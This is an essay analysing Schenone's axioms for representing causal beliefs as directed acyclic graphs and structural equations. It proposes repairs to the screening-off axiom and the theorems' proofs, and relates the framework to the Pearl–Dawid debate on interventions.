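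Heckerman and Shachter's full definition covers causes that are not themselves decisions. In their example, a doctor recommends a drug to a patient who may or may not follow the advice. They list twelve possible states, which include patients who comply, patients who do the opposite, and patients who take the drug or refuse it whatever the doctor says. In every state, any two recommendations that would lead the patient to the same decision about taking the drug would also lead to the same outcome. Recovery is then "unresponsive" to the recommendation "in states limited by" taking the drug. A set of variables C is a set of causes of x, relative to the available decisions, if x is unresponsive to those decisions in states limited by C and no smaller part of C meets this condition. Taking the drug is therefore a cause of recovery relative to the recommendation.

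Probabilities matter here only for determining which states are possible. Heckerman and Shachter illustrate the difference between causation and probabilistic dependence with a bet on a fair coin. The chance of winning is one half whether we bet on heads or tails, so winning is independent of the bet. But however the coin lands, changing the bet would change whether we win, so the bet is a cause of winning. Under Schenone's definition, the bet is not a cause of winning when the bet and the win are the only variables listed.

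The drawback, as with Kane's degree, is that nobody can observe these states in full. Heckerman and Shachter reply that, in their experience, decision makers are comfortable with the limited counterfactual questions that the definition requires. Others want to avoid such questions altogether. Shpitser (2022), in *Comment on "Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality"*, describes the statistician Philip Dawid's decision-theoretic approach to causal inference as using graphs, interventions and decision nodes without mentioning counterfactual quantities. Dawid considered counterfactuals dangerous because they are untestable. Pearl answers that the same objection would have delayed the concept of a probability distribution.

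Kim and Lee do differ in what they would pay for information, and this supports Heckerman and Shachter. Suppose each receives $1 for each patient who recovers, and each is offered a test that reveals which patients the drug helps. Kim could then treat exactly those patients, and all of them would recover, so the test is worth up to 50 cents per patient to Kim and nothing to Lee. Heckerman and Shachter make a similar point about a test for how susceptible a smoker's lungs are to cancer.

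Schenone can accommodate this by adding the patient's type to the list. If Kim forces the type, giving or withholding the drug moves the probability of recovery between nearly 0 and nearly 1, and the drug becomes a direct cause. (The probability cannot reach 0 or 1 because the framework does not allow impossible states.) But the completeness condition does not require Kim to add the type, because the type has no influence on who takes the drug and so is not a confounder. The list of two variables already satisfies the condition. "No cause" is still a reasonable conclusion for a doctor who has to treat everyone or no one, since the choice makes no difference to how many patients recover, but it is a poor one for a doctor deciding whether to look for a test for the type.

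### What counts as forcing a variable

Unlike Schenone, Heckerman and Shachter also define causes relative to decisions. A patient's genes cannot be a cause of recovery relative to a recommendation, because no recommendation changes them. To call the genes a cause, we have to name a decision that would change them, such as gene therapy, even if it isn't feasible. Whether a variable is a cause can depend on which decision we name. In another of their examples, someone may believe that sex is a cause of breast cancer relative to altering an embryo's chromosomes, but not relative to surgery at birth. Schenone's policies set a variable to a value without specifying how anyone would do it.

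An intervention can have side effects. Heckerman and Shachter imagine making a person wealthy by giving them money they know is stolen. If the person then becomes unhappy, we should not conclude that wealth causes unhappiness, since the theft may have caused it directly. They argue that theories which take interventions as given, including Pearl's, already rely on an understanding of cause and effect to tell a clean intervention from one with side effects. In their own theory, a decision intervenes cleanly on a variable only if all its other effects come through that variable.

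Schenone also takes interventions as given, so the objection applies to forced degrees. Suppose that, with ability fixed, Kane has a 0.6 chance of high earnings whether or not he chooses to get a degree, but that being forced through college would embitter him and reduce the chance to 0.5. Education would then be a direct cause of earnings under Schenone's definition. A decision maker with these beliefs would violate the completeness condition, because observing a degree leaves the probability at 0.6 while forcing one lowers it. But a missing common cause or a change in attitude to risk can produce the same violation, so an analyst who finds one still has to work out whether the problem is the list of variables, the utilities or the intervention itself.

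## When causal beliefs can be drawn as a directed acyclic graph

Schenone uses three axioms to keep loops out of a decision maker's causal graph and to make the graph fit the decision maker's probabilities. The first main theorem is that the axioms hold exactly when a single directed acyclic graph summarises both the decision maker's causal beliefs and the independence relations in their probabilities. The central idea is sound, but parts of the axioms and the theorem need repair.

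### No causal loops

The acyclicity axiom requires every set of variables to include at least one that has no direct cause in the set. This is equivalent to requiring that no variable is an indirect cause of itself. A loop violates the axiom because each variable in it has a direct cause that is also in the loop. Conversely, if every variable in a set has a direct cause in the set, we can keep tracing causes backwards within it. Because the set is finite, we eventually return to a variable we have already passed, which completes a loop.

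Schenone defends this as a requirement on explanations. Someone who explains how several variables are related, using only those variables, has to start from one that the others do not explain. A model with no starting point describes identities, in which one quantity is a combination of others. The obvious objection is that some systems are circular, because any two of a car's distance, travel time and average speed determine the third. Schenone replies that distance and time do not cause speed but define it, so speed should not be on the list of variables. The reply is right, but the example hardly tests the axiom, because the ban on impossible states already excludes a list that includes combinations such as 100 kilometres covered in two hours at an average speed of 80 kilometres an hour.

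Supply and demand are a better test. The economists James Heckman and Rodrigo Pinto have raised the concern that a ban on loops stops people from reasoning with equilibrium equations, and Schenone takes it up. Suppose that at a price of p dollars, buyers want 10 − p units and sellers offer p units. The market is in equilibrium at a price of $5, where both quantities are 5. Price and quantity seem to determine each other.

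Schenone answers that these equations describe where the market settles but not how it gets there. In one possible mechanism, this period's price determines how much people want to buy and sell this period, and any excess demand raises the next period's price. Suppose the price starts at 3, where buyers want 7 units and sellers offer 3. If the price rises each period by a quarter of the excess demand, it goes to 4, then 4.5, then 4.75, and approaches 5. Every arrow goes from a price to the same period's quantities, or from quantities to the next period's price, so the graph has no cycles.

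This works as long as the list of variables has a separate price and quantity for each period. A person who lists only the year's average price and average quantity may well think that forcing either would change the other, and to satisfy the axiom they must then split the year into periods. They lose nothing by doing so, since a year-long price control, for example, forces the price in every period. But the axiom then becomes a requirement about how finely to describe the world, which an analyst with only annual data may be unable to meet.

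### Direct causes that stay informative

The informativeness axiom concerns what the direct causes of a variable i reveal about it. Suppose the decision maker has forced some set of variables H and observed some of the direct causes of i, which we can call J. Let R be the direct causes of i that remain. If there are any, the axiom requires that

i is not independent of R given J, after forcing H.

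In terms of choice, someone betting on i would pay at least a small fee to learn R. Schenone's reason is that causes are the "most proximal" sources of information about their effects. If Alex knew Kane's ability and could learn nothing more about Kane's earnings from his degree, Alex should not call the degree a direct cause of those earnings.

Part of this follows from the definition of a direct cause. Once the decision maker has forced every other variable, forcing a direct cause makes a difference, and by the completeness condition, observing it makes the same difference. The axiom extends this to cases where the decision maker has forced only some variables or none. It rules out believing that a degree affects earnings if somebody has set Kane's ability, but not if his ability developed naturally.

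A direct cause may not help predict its effect on its own. In the example where the two effects of ability cancel, Morgan thinks that ability is a direct cause of earnings, but would learn nothing about Kane's earnings from his ability alone. These beliefs are not irrational, but they violate the September 2019 form of Schenone's axiom, which required that no direct cause ever be independent of its effect, whatever else the decision maker has forced or observed. The April 2020 form allows effects to cancel because it applies to all the remaining causes together. If Morgan has forced and observed nothing, these are ability and education, and the probability of high earnings varies between 0.4 and 0.7 depending on both.

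### What direct causes screen off

The screening-off axiom is about pairs of variables with no arrow between them. Suppose Alex thinks that Kane's ability influences both his education and his earnings, and that his education influences his earnings only through his first job. Kane's education then helps Alex predict Kane's earnings, because it is a sign of both his ability and the job he got. But if Alex already knows Kane's ability and first job, Kane's education adds nothing to the prediction, and Alex should not pay to learn it.

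Schenone argues that, in general, if neither of two variables directly causes the other, any information one carries about the other must pass through some third variable. If information about education could reach earnings without passing through any direct cause of either, education would be a more immediate source of information about earnings than the causes of earnings are, and so would itself be a direct cause of earnings.

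The argument assumes that the list includes everything relevant. If family connections influence both education and earnings, the axiom requires that Alex list them, even in the case the completeness condition does not cover.

### A common effect in the wrong place

Schenone's wording of the axiom goes further than the argument for it. Write Ca(i) for the set of direct causes of i. In the April 2020 text, if neither i nor j directly causes the other, then after forcing any set of variables K,

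i is independent of j given Ca(i), Ca(j) and J,

where J is any set of other variables that the decision maker has not forced. (Forced causes drop out of the condition.) Schenone describes the variables in J as additional "noncauses". But nothing stops J from containing an effect of both i and j.

Take two fair coins and a bell that rings with probability 0.9 if they match and 0.1 if they do not. Each coin is a direct cause of the bell, neither coin affects the other, and nothing on the list affects the coins. With the bell in J, the axiom therefore requires the coins to be independent once we know whether the bell rang, and they are not. Given a ring, the first coin has a 0.5 chance of being heads. If we then learn that the second coin is heads, the chance becomes

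(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

Someone who has heard the bell and will win a dollar for guessing the first coin correctly should pay up to 40 cents to see the second coin, but according to the axiom they should pay nothing.

These are sensible beliefs, and a graph with an arrow from each coin to the bell summarises them perfectly. So the existence of a graph does not imply the axiom, contrary to Theorem 1. The 2020 proof is incomplete because it establishes the axiom only when J is empty.

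The problem extends beyond the bell example. If two variables are independent both before and after we learn a third, yes-or-no variable, the third can depend on at most one of them. With only three variables, the axioms as worded therefore rule out any case in which two causes with no arrow between them share a yes-or-no effect. Schenone's own example has the same structure, with education and ability as independent influences on occupation.

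Schenone's February 2019 text already has this problem. It covers informativeness and screening-off in one axiom and lets the decision maker condition on any set that contains the causes of i. The September 2019 text conditions only on the causes of the two variables, which keeps common effects out, but it has two other faults. Its informativeness axiom excludes the bell, because one coin alone gives no information about whether the bell rings. Its screening-off axiom is too weak, because it compares variables only in pairs. Suppose a hidden operator sets both coins and the bell in the same pattern as before, and none of the three affects the others. Any two of them are then independent, whether or not anyone forces the third, so these beliefs satisfy all the September axioms. But the three together are not independent, so a graph without arrows cannot fit these beliefs.

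In every such graph, after any intervention, each remaining variable is independent of all its other non-descendants together, given its remaining direct causes. The first coin has no direct causes, and its only non-descendant is the second coin, from which it is independent. The condition doesn't restrict how the coins are related once we hear the bell, because the bell is a descendant of both. With the hidden operator there are no arrows, so the condition would require the bell to be independent of the two coins together, which it is not.

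| Version of the axioms | Coins affect the bell (a graph fits) | Hidden operator (no graph fits) |
|---|---|---|
| Schenone, February 2019 | Violated | Violated |
| Schenone, September 2019 | Violated | Satisfied |
| April 2020 | Violated | Violated |
| April 2020, with the non-descendant condition | Satisfied | Violated |

The repair is minor because Schenone's 2020 proof derives the non-descendant condition from the stronger axiom and then uses only that condition to construct the graph. Schenone revised the paper again in July 2024. The new abstract still mentions axioms for when a directed acyclic graph represents the causal model but does not state them, so anyone relying on the theorem should check how the revised text words this axiom.

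### One graph for every intervention

Schenone's graph has to fit the decision maker's beliefs after every possible intervention, whereas a graph in the usual statistical sense has to fit only one probability distribution. When the decision maker intervenes to set some variables, Schenone deletes them from the graph, along with every arrow into or out of them. Alex's graph has arrows from ability to education and from both to earnings. If Alex forces Kane to get a degree, only the arrow from ability to earnings is left. If Alex only observes that Kane has a degree, Schenone keeps education in the graph, because the degree is still a sign of ability.

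A graph represents the decision maker's beliefs if it meets three conditions. The first is that, after every intervention, the shortened graph fits the intervention belief:

μₜ(x) = the product, over the remaining variables i, of μₜ(xᵢ given the remaining parents of i),

where t stands for the forced variables and their values. After a forced degree, for instance, Alex gives a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 to high ability with high earnings, and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to low ability with high earnings. These add up to the 0.70 that Alex revealed earlier by betting.

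The graph must also have no superfluous arrows. Finally, a direction condition requires the equation from the completeness condition to hold for every arrow. If an arrow runs from j to i, observing j and forcing j must lead to the same belief about i once the decision maker has forced everything else.

The ban on superfluous arrows makes more sense if an arrow counts as superfluous only when we could drop it whatever values the forced variables take. Schenone's definition instead applies the ban separately to each forced value. Suppose a degree raises earnings only for people of high ability. Education is then a direct cause of earnings, but once Alex has forced Kane's ability to be low, education and earnings are independent, and the arrow between them is superfluous in that distribution. Taken literally, the definition would leave Alex without any graph, even though these beliefs can satisfy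 the axioms.

### The theorem and its proof

According to Theorem 1, under Assumption 1 a decision maker's beliefs satisfy the three axioms if and only if some directed acyclic graph represents them, and the causal graph is the only one that does.

To get from the axioms to a graph, we draw the causal graph and check that it represents the beliefs. By acyclicity, we can order the variables so that causes come before their effects. After any intervention, the probability of a combination of values is the product of each remaining variable's probability conditional on all the earlier ones. None of the earlier variables is a descendant of the later one, so by screening-off we can drop all of them except its direct causes. This gives the product formula, and by informativeness we cannot drop any of the direct causes. The direction condition is the completeness condition from Assumption 1.

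For the other half of the theorem, suppose that a graph G represents the beliefs. Schenone first shows that the arrows of G match the direct causes. Suppose G has an arrow from j to i, and let the decision maker force every variable except these two. Since the arrow is not superfluous, observing j changes beliefs about i. By the direction condition, forcing j changes them too, so j is a direct cause of i. Conversely, suppose j is a direct cause of i. By the completeness condition, i and j are correlated once the decision maker has forced everything else, so G must have an arrow between them. If that arrow runs from j to i, then G is the causal graph, and the axioms follow. Acyclicity holds because G has no loops, informativeness holds because G has no superfluous arrows, and the corrected form of screening-off follows from the product formula.

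The "if" in that last step is the weak point. Suppose two friends each go to half of all parties and make the same choice 80% of the time. A decision maker thinks that forcing either friend to go would raise the other's chance of going to 0.8, and that keeping either at home would lower it to 0.2. Each friend's attendance is then a direct cause of the other's, which violates acyclicity. But observing either friend's choice gives the same chances for the other as forcing that choice, so a graph with a single arrow between them, in either direction, represents these beliefs.

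Schenone recognises that a representing graph can leave out an arrow when two variables cause each other, and states in a corollary that the graph must be the causal graph if no two variables do. But the proof of the theorem is circular, because it uses uniqueness to establish acyclicity. We can close the gap by strengthening the direction condition, so that observing and forcing must agree along each arrow and disagree against it. The two friends then have no graph. With this change and the two earlier repairs, the theorem holds in both directions, at least if every combination of values stays possible after each intervention.

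### Whether this is the only definition of cause

Schenone concludes from uniqueness that no other definition of cause satisfies the axioms. A researcher may have a different criterion in mind, but if causes in that sense obey the axioms, exactly one graph represents them. In the February 2019 version, Schenone even says that any formal discussion of causality must begin with a family of intervention beliefs and a graph that represents it.

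The three axioms alone do not support this. Suppose education and earnings are the only two variables, and Alex thinks education affects earnings. Under a perverse definition, x "causes" y whenever y causes x in Schenone's sense, so earnings "cause" education. All three axioms still hold, because there is no loop, earnings are informative about education, and there is no unlinked pair to which screening-off could apply. The reversed definition also satisfies the axioms for Morgan's original chain from ability through education to earnings, because the reversed chain implies the same independence relations after every intervention. It fails for the coins and the bell, because if the bell caused both coins, they would have to be independent once we knew whether it rang.

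The axioms do determine which pairs of variables have an arrow between them. Once the decision maker has forced all the other variables, informativeness requires two linked variables to be correlated, and screening-off requires two unlinked ones to be independent. Any two definitions that satisfy the axioms for the same beliefs therefore link the same pairs.

The direction of the arrows comes from the direction condition, which Schenone builds into the meaning of "represents". But anyone who accepts that forcing a cause has the same effect on beliefs as observing it, with everything else fixed, has already tied causes to interventions. Someone who rejects that tie can accept all three axioms and still reject Schenone's definition. Schenone puts this correctly in a more guarded sentence in the February 2019 text, claiming only that one definition is both representable by a graph and consistent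 with an interventionist view of causation.

Some respected definitions of causation violate the axioms. Under Pearl's total-effect definition, ability is a cause of earnings in Morgan's original chain. But a direct arrow from ability to earnings would violate informativeness, because ability doesn't help predict earnings once Morgan knows Kane's education. Heckerman and Shachter's definition also violates informativeness, because it makes the drug a cause of recovery for Kim, who believes treatment and recovery are independent.

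Schenone encourages researchers who disagree with the definition to avoid models based on graphs. This is bad advice for users of Pearl's definition, because they can draw arrows only for direct causes and still work out total effects from the graph.

The theorem matters more for people who already use causal graphs without defining what a cause is. If a researcher writes down a probability distribution for each policy and a graph that represents all these distributions, the arrows in the graph represent direct causes in Schenone's sense, whatever the researcher meant by them.

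Even so, the graph determines very few of the probabilities. Alex could give an able graduate a 0.9 chance of high earnings if nobody intervenes, but only a 0.6 chance if somebody has fixed the graduate's ability and degree, and the same graph could represent both beliefs. The axioms compare observations made after the same intervention, and apart from the completeness condition, nothing connects beliefs after one intervention with beliefs after another. Schenone therefore presents Theorem 1 as a foundation for describing a causal structure, but not for measuring effects. Researchers seldom have data on interventions, so they also need the invariance axiom to estimate an effect from what they observe.

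## When the effects of intervening can be computed from observation

So far, we have taken Alex's 0.70 chance of high earnings after a forced degree as given. Schenone's invariance axiom lets an analyst calculate it from the probabilities of the eight states, because the axiom relates a decision maker's beliefs after an intervention to their beliefs when nobody intervenes.

### Observed and forced causes

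Suppose the decision maker knows the value of every direct cause of a variable i. Under the invariance axiom, it makes no difference to their bets on i which of those values they observed and which they forced. It also makes no difference if they have forced variables that are not causes of i. In terms of beliefs,

μₜ(i given its remaining direct causes) = μ(i given all its direct causes),

where t again stands for the forced variables and their values, and every cause has the same value on both sides. So if Alex gives an able graduate a 0.9 chance of high earnings when nobody intervenes, Alex must also give 0.9 when somebody has fixed the graduate's ability, degree or both.

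Schenone defends the axiom by asking what information the decision maker would lose by forcing a cause. If Alex knows only that Kane has a degree, it matters whether Kane chose it, because a chosen degree is a sign of ability. If Alex already knows Kane's ability, this indirect information has no value, so Alex should not pay even a small fee to replace an observed degree with a forced one, or the reverse. Forcing something that is not a cause also provides no information. For example, once Alex knows that Kane is able, forcing Kane's earnings to be high leaves the chance that he has a degree at 0.8.

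This argument shows that Alex loses no information, but intervening could also change how earnings respond to ability and education. Schenone recognises that the axiom rules this out, since it implies that intervening does not in itself change the decision maker's view of how the world works. That is an assumption about the world, and someone can reject it without reasoning badly.

The invariance axiom makes part of Assumption 1 redundant. Suppose Alex has forced Kane's ability. By the axiom, Alex's beliefs about earnings after observing a degree and after forcing one both equal μ(L given A, E), so they equal each other. The same reasoning works for any cause and effect, so the axiom implies the completeness condition. It also guarantees that every combination of values stays possible after an intervention, which Theorem 1 requires but Assumption 1 does not imply.

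### Structural equations and do-probabilities

Pearl calculates the effects of interventions from structural equations. Each variable has one equation, which gives its value as a function of its parents in the graph and a noise term, and the noise terms are independent of one another. Schenone compares these functions to production functions, with earnings "produced" from ability, education and luck. For Alex's beliefs we can write

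A = 1 if α ≤ 0.5, and 0 otherwise,
E = 1 if ε ≤ 0.2 + 0.6A, and 0 otherwise,
L = 1 if λ ≤ 0.3 + 0.2E + 0.4A, and 0 otherwise,

where the noise terms α, ε and λ are each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If Kane is able and has a degree, he earns well whenever λ is at most 0.9, which has a probability of 0.9. The three equations reproduce the probabilities of all eight states.

To find the do-probability of high earnings after a forced degree, we delete the equation for E, put E = 1 into the equations that remain, and calculate the probability of L = 1 from those. The last equation becomes "L = 1 if λ ≤ 0.5 + 0.4A". The equation for A is unchanged, so Kane still has a 0.5 chance of high ability. The do-probability is therefore

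0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.70.

Setting E = 0 instead gives 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.50. Forcing a degree rather than forbidding one therefore raises the chance of high earnings by 0.20, whereas the observed difference between graduates and non-graduates is 0.44. The other 0.24 comes from ability. The probability of being able is 0.8 for graduates and 0.2 for non-graduates, and ability adds 0.4 to the chance of high earnings at either level of education, which gives (0.8 − 0.2) × 0.4 = 0.24.

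In Robin's equations, by contrast, L = 1 if λ ≤ 0.34 + 0.52A, and education depends on both ability and earnings. Deleting the equation for education therefore has no effect on earnings.

| Probability of high earnings | Degree | No degree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex or Robin observes education | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Alex forces education | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Robin forces education | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

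Both sets of equations fit the same eight probabilities, and both people can satisfy the invariance axiom. Analysts therefore also need the graph, and Schenone's summary that the axiom allows them to quantify causal effects "in terms of correlation structures alone" is too strong.

Drawing the graph takes only yes-or-no judgements about which interventions would make any difference. The analyst can then use the axiom to calculate the sizes of the effects. So the method is not circular, even though Schenone defines the graph by what the decision maker believes after interventions, which is what the analyst wants to calculate. For Kane, an analyst who knows the graph needs only the seven independent numbers in μ to work out all 37 numbers in Alex's intervention beliefs.

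### Theorem 2 and its proof

By Theorem 2, a decision maker satisfies all four axioms under Assumption 1 if and only if some system of structural equations with independent noise has do-probabilities that equal the decision maker's beliefs after every intervention and a graph that represents those beliefs.

The proof constructs the equations like those for Alex above. Each variable gets a noise term spread evenly between 0 and 1. For each combination of values of its direct causes, we cut the interval from 0 to 1 into one piece for each value of the variable. The length of a piece is the probability the decision maker gives that value after forcing the causes to take those values. The variable takes the value whose piece contains the noise term. For example, with ability and education both forced to 1, high earnings get a piece of length 0.9 and low earnings a piece of length 0.1.

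By the invariance axiom, these lengths are also the ordinary conditional probabilities, so the equations reproduce μ. Now suppose the decision maker forces some variables. By Theorem 1, the belief about the rest is a product with one factor for each remaining variable, and by the invariance axiom each factor is the same as before the intervention:

μₜ(x) = the product, over the remaining variables i, of μ(xᵢ given all the direct causes of i).

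Deleting the equations for the forced variables and filling in their values gives the same product, so the intervention belief is the do-probability.

For the other direction, Schenone observes that a structural equation takes only the values of the causes as inputs, not whether somebody forced those values, so do-probabilities satisfy the invariance axiom automatically.

Theorem 2 has the same problem with the screening-off axiom. Beliefs about the two coins and the bell are easy to write as structural equations, but they violate the axiom as worded in 2020, so the theorem needs the same repair. The two friends who go to parties together are no longer a problem. In a system of equations without loops, forcing an effect never changes its cause, so no such system can match a belief that each friend's choice influences the other's.

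The theorem determines the do-probabilities but not the equations. In the equations above, a degree never harms anyone. Among able people, 20% earn well only with a degree, 70% earn well either way and 10% never do. We could instead let an able person without a degree earn well whenever λ is more than 0.3. The probabilities would still be 0.9 and 0.7, but 30% of able people would earn well only with a degree and 10% only without one. No intervention belief distinguishes the two sets of equations, just as none distinguished Kim from Lee, so an analyst who constructs equations by Schenone's method should not use them to say whether a degree would have helped a particular person.

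### An effect of being in an experiment

To see that the invariance axiom adds something to the other three, suppose Alex thinks that people do worse when they know they are in an experiment. Any intervention at all, whichever variable it forces, lowers each chance of high earnings by 0.1:

| Ability, education | No intervention | After any intervention that leaves earnings to nature |
|---|---|---|
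| High, degree | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| High, no degree | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Low, degree | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Low, no degree | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Alex's graph still represents these beliefs. Ability and education remain direct causes of earnings, they remain informative about earnings after every intervention, and there are no loops. The completeness condition holds as well, because it compares observing a degree with forcing one after Alex has already forced Kane's ability. Kane is in an experiment in both situations, so his chance of high earnings is 0.8 in both. (With only education and earnings on the list, the condition would compare an experiment with no experiment, and these beliefs would violate it.)

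But after forcing a degree, Alex now gives high earnings a probability of

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.60,

and not the 0.70 that Pearl's method gives. The bet that pays $1 for high earnings and costs $1 for low ones is worth 20 cents to Alex instead of 40.

The difference between forcing a degree and forbidding one is still 0.20, since both probabilities fall by 0.1. Someone comparing the two groups in an experiment would therefore see nothing wrong with Pearl's calculation. But it would mislead a politician deciding whether to intervene at all, because Kane's chance of high earnings is 0.60 whether he is forced to get a degree or left alone. The degree raises his chance by 0.1, and being in the experiment lowers it by the same amount.

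The result would be different if only forced degrees carried a stigma. Such a stigma violates the completeness condition, as Kane's bitterness at being forced through college does, so these beliefs fail before the invariance axiom is applied.

Users of structural equations generally assume that there are no such effects, and call this assumption autonomy. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) quotes Pearl's version, that "external changes affecting one equation do not imply changes to the others". In the experiment example, however, replacing the equation for education also changes the one for earnings. Schenone's contribution is to separate this assumption from the rest of the theory. A decision maker can have causal beliefs that fit a graph perfectly and still have good reason to reject do-probabilities.

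### Two rules for replacing interventions with observations

Pearl also has a set of rules, the causal calculus, for converting statements about interventions into statements about observations. Schenone uses two of them, and both refer to blocked paths, which carry no information given what we already know.

The exchange rule gives a condition under which forcing a variable and observing it lead to the same belief about an outcome. To check the condition, we delete from the causal graph every arrow out of the variable and every arrow into any variable already forced. If the variables whose values we already know block all the remaining paths between the variable and the outcome, we can replace forcing with observing.

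Under the elimination rule, we can ignore an intervention if it makes no difference to the outcome. This time we keep the arrows out of the variable and delete the arrows into it, unless it is an ancestor of something we have observed. If what we know then blocks every path between the variable and the outcome, we can ignore the intervention.

Together the rules give Alex's 0.70. When we delete the arrow from education to earnings, the only path left between them runs through ability, and knowing Kane's ability blocks it. So P(L=1 given A, after forcing E=1) equals P(L=1 given A, E=1). When we delete the arrow into education, its only path to ability runs through earnings. That path is blocked because earnings is a common effect that we have not observed, so forcing a degree leaves the chance of high ability at 0.5. The two values of P(L=1 given A, E=1) are 0.9 and 0.5, and averaging them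 with equal weights gives 0.70. The first step fails if we don't know Kane's ability, so Alex cannot use the observed 0.82.

By Proposition 2, if a decision maker satisfies the first three axioms, the invariance axiom holds if and only if both rules hold and using them repeatedly is enough to derive every intervention belief that can be derived from observation. The part about repeated use relies on an earlier result by Huang and Valtorta. Pearl's calculus has another rule, about when an observation is irrelevant after an intervention, but it follows from the graph fitting the beliefs after every intervention, which Theorem 1 already covers.

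If an analyst has data on every variable, the product formula gives all the intervention beliefs and there is little need for the rules. They are useful when the data leave something out. Shpitser works through an important case, the front-door model, which we can adapt to Kane. Suppose that ability influences education and earnings but nobody has measured it, and that education affects earnings only by helping people get a skilled first job. Half of all people have a degree. Of these, 80% get a skilled job, compared with 30% of the rest. The data on earnings are:

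| Chance of high earnings | Degree | No degree |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled first job | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| Other first job | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Within each row, graduates do better only because they tend to be more able. Averaging across each row gives the chance of high earnings after forcing the job: 0.70 for a skilled job and 0.40 for any other. The exchange rule lets us use the observed 80% and 30% as the chances of a skilled job after forcing or forbidding a degree. The chance of high earnings is therefore 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.64 if we force a degree, and 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.49 if we forbid one. So, without any data on ability, we find that education raises the chance of high earnings by 0.15, which is less than the observed gap of 0.39 between graduates and others.

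This derivation assumes that someone could force the first job. Shpitser shows that the same formula holds even if forcing the job makes no sense, provided that forcing education does. Schenone's axiom covers interventions on every variable, including ability, which is far more than the politician's question requires, because an analyst needs invariance only for interventions on education to get the 0.70.

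### When a real action counts as an intervention

An intervention in a causal model deletes an equation, which a politician can only try to imitate with a real action such as passing a law. Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, point out that a causal model makes predictions about real outcomes only once we decide which actions correspond to which interventions. An action that counts as an intervention on education should presumably change education in the intended way without changing, for example, how earnings depend on it. Printing a diploma for everyone would put E = 1 on their records without teaching them anything. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* (2022) proposes that we judge an intervention by the effect we want to know about. The effect must itself be well defined, and the intervention must be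 a suitable means of identifying it. By that standard, printing diplomas is a poor way to learn how college affects earnings.

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) adds to each problem an indicator for how a value arose, which makes the link between actions and interventions explicit. For Kane's education, the indicator F is 1 if somebody imposes a degree, 0 if somebody forbids one, and ∅ if nobody intervenes, much like an entry in one of Schenone's policies. F has no probability, because it records a decision. Causal assumptions then become claims that certain probabilities are the same for every value of F. Two such claims are enough for Alex's calculation: the distribution of ability doesn't depend on F, and neither does the distribution of earnings once we know ability and education.

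To examine when claims like these are reasonable, Dawid distinguishes the treatment a person was going to get from the treatment they actually get. Suppose somebody forces a degree on everyone. Half of them would have taken one anyway, and Dawid assumes that their chance of high earnings is the same as if nobody had intervened, 0.82. The other half would not have taken one. Only 20% of them are able, so their chance with a degree is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. The average of 0.82 and 0.58 is 0.70, as before. This breakdown is more useful to the politician than the average, because the law changes education only for the people who would not have taken a degree, and it raises their chance of high earnings from 0.38 to 0.58.

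Observational data can't confirm the 0.58 directly, because they include nobody who would have chosen not to go to college but got a degree anyway. We have to argue that, among people of equal ability, those who choose college would do no better with a degree than those who don't choose it would. Dawid calls this condition ignorability. The most convincing argument for it is random assignment, but degrees are not assigned at random.

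The 0.82 also depends on what Dawid calls distributional consistency, the assumption that imposing a degree on someone who was going to get one anyway changes nothing. Dawid describes this as "not entirely trivial" but assumes it from then on. The experiment effect violates it, because would-be graduates who knew they were in an experiment would have a 0.72 chance of high earnings instead of 0.82. The invariance axiom thus combines ignorability with distributional consistency, and the two need different kinds of evidence. A better list of background variables can support ignorability, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way when somebody intervenes.

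Dawid extends the approach to larger graphs with a proof that treats the indicators as if they were independent random variables. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) objects that this step does not fit Dawid's own framework, but finds that the conclusions are correct.

### Pearl's objection and Dawid's answer

After Dawid's paper appeared in a journal in 2021, Shpitser and Pearl both published replies. Shpitser likes that Dawid's approach needs interventions on only some of the variables, which is closer to how experts in a subject think. But Shpitser doubts that causal inference is only an aid to decisions, since many researchers run studies to establish a relationship of scientific interest, without a particular decision in mind. Shpitser also sees nothing in the approach that requires the variables to form a directed acyclic graph. By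 Schenone's Theorem 1, the beliefs of a decision maker who accepts the axioms fit such a graph, which is one possible reason to require it.

*Causation and decision* (Pearl, 2022) argues that the indicators are redundant. Alex's and Robin's graphs fit the same data, but adding F to them has different consequences. Earnings are independent of F given ability and education in Alex's graph, and unconditionally independent of F in Robin's. An analyst therefore needs causal knowledge to decide where F goes, and Pearl thinks the arrows already contain that knowledge. Pearl used such indicators in the early 1990s and dropped them for this reason. Pearl also thinks people store causal knowledge as a picture of which variables "listen to" which others, and that this picture includes causes nobody can manipulate, such as the moon's effect on the tides.

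In *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality: Response to Pearl*, Dawid (2022) agrees that the starting graph must be causal and denies ever having proposed to add indicators to a purely statistical one. Dawid says that every variable in Pearl's graph has an indicator that Pearl leaves out of the drawing. The graph's causal content is that each variable's distribution given its parents is the same whether or not somebody intervened. This is nearly word for word what Schenone's invariance axiom requires.

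So Pearl and Dawid largely agree on what a causal graph means, but disagree about whether to draw the indicators. The experiment effect is a reason to draw them, because an analyst who suspects such an effect can add an arrow from F directly to earnings, which Pearl's usual graph cannot show. Pearl is right, though, that the analyst must get the knowledge of which way the arrows point from some source. Schenone's framework gets it from beliefs about interventions, which puts Schenone closer to Dawid but makes the moon and the tides as awkward for the framework as Kane's ability.

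Dawid also complains that users of structural equations assume, without justification, that replacing an equation with a constant is the right way to model an intervention. Theorem 2 states this assumption as a precise condition on choices, so analysts can at least see what they are accepting. It does not help them judge whether a particular law meets that condition.

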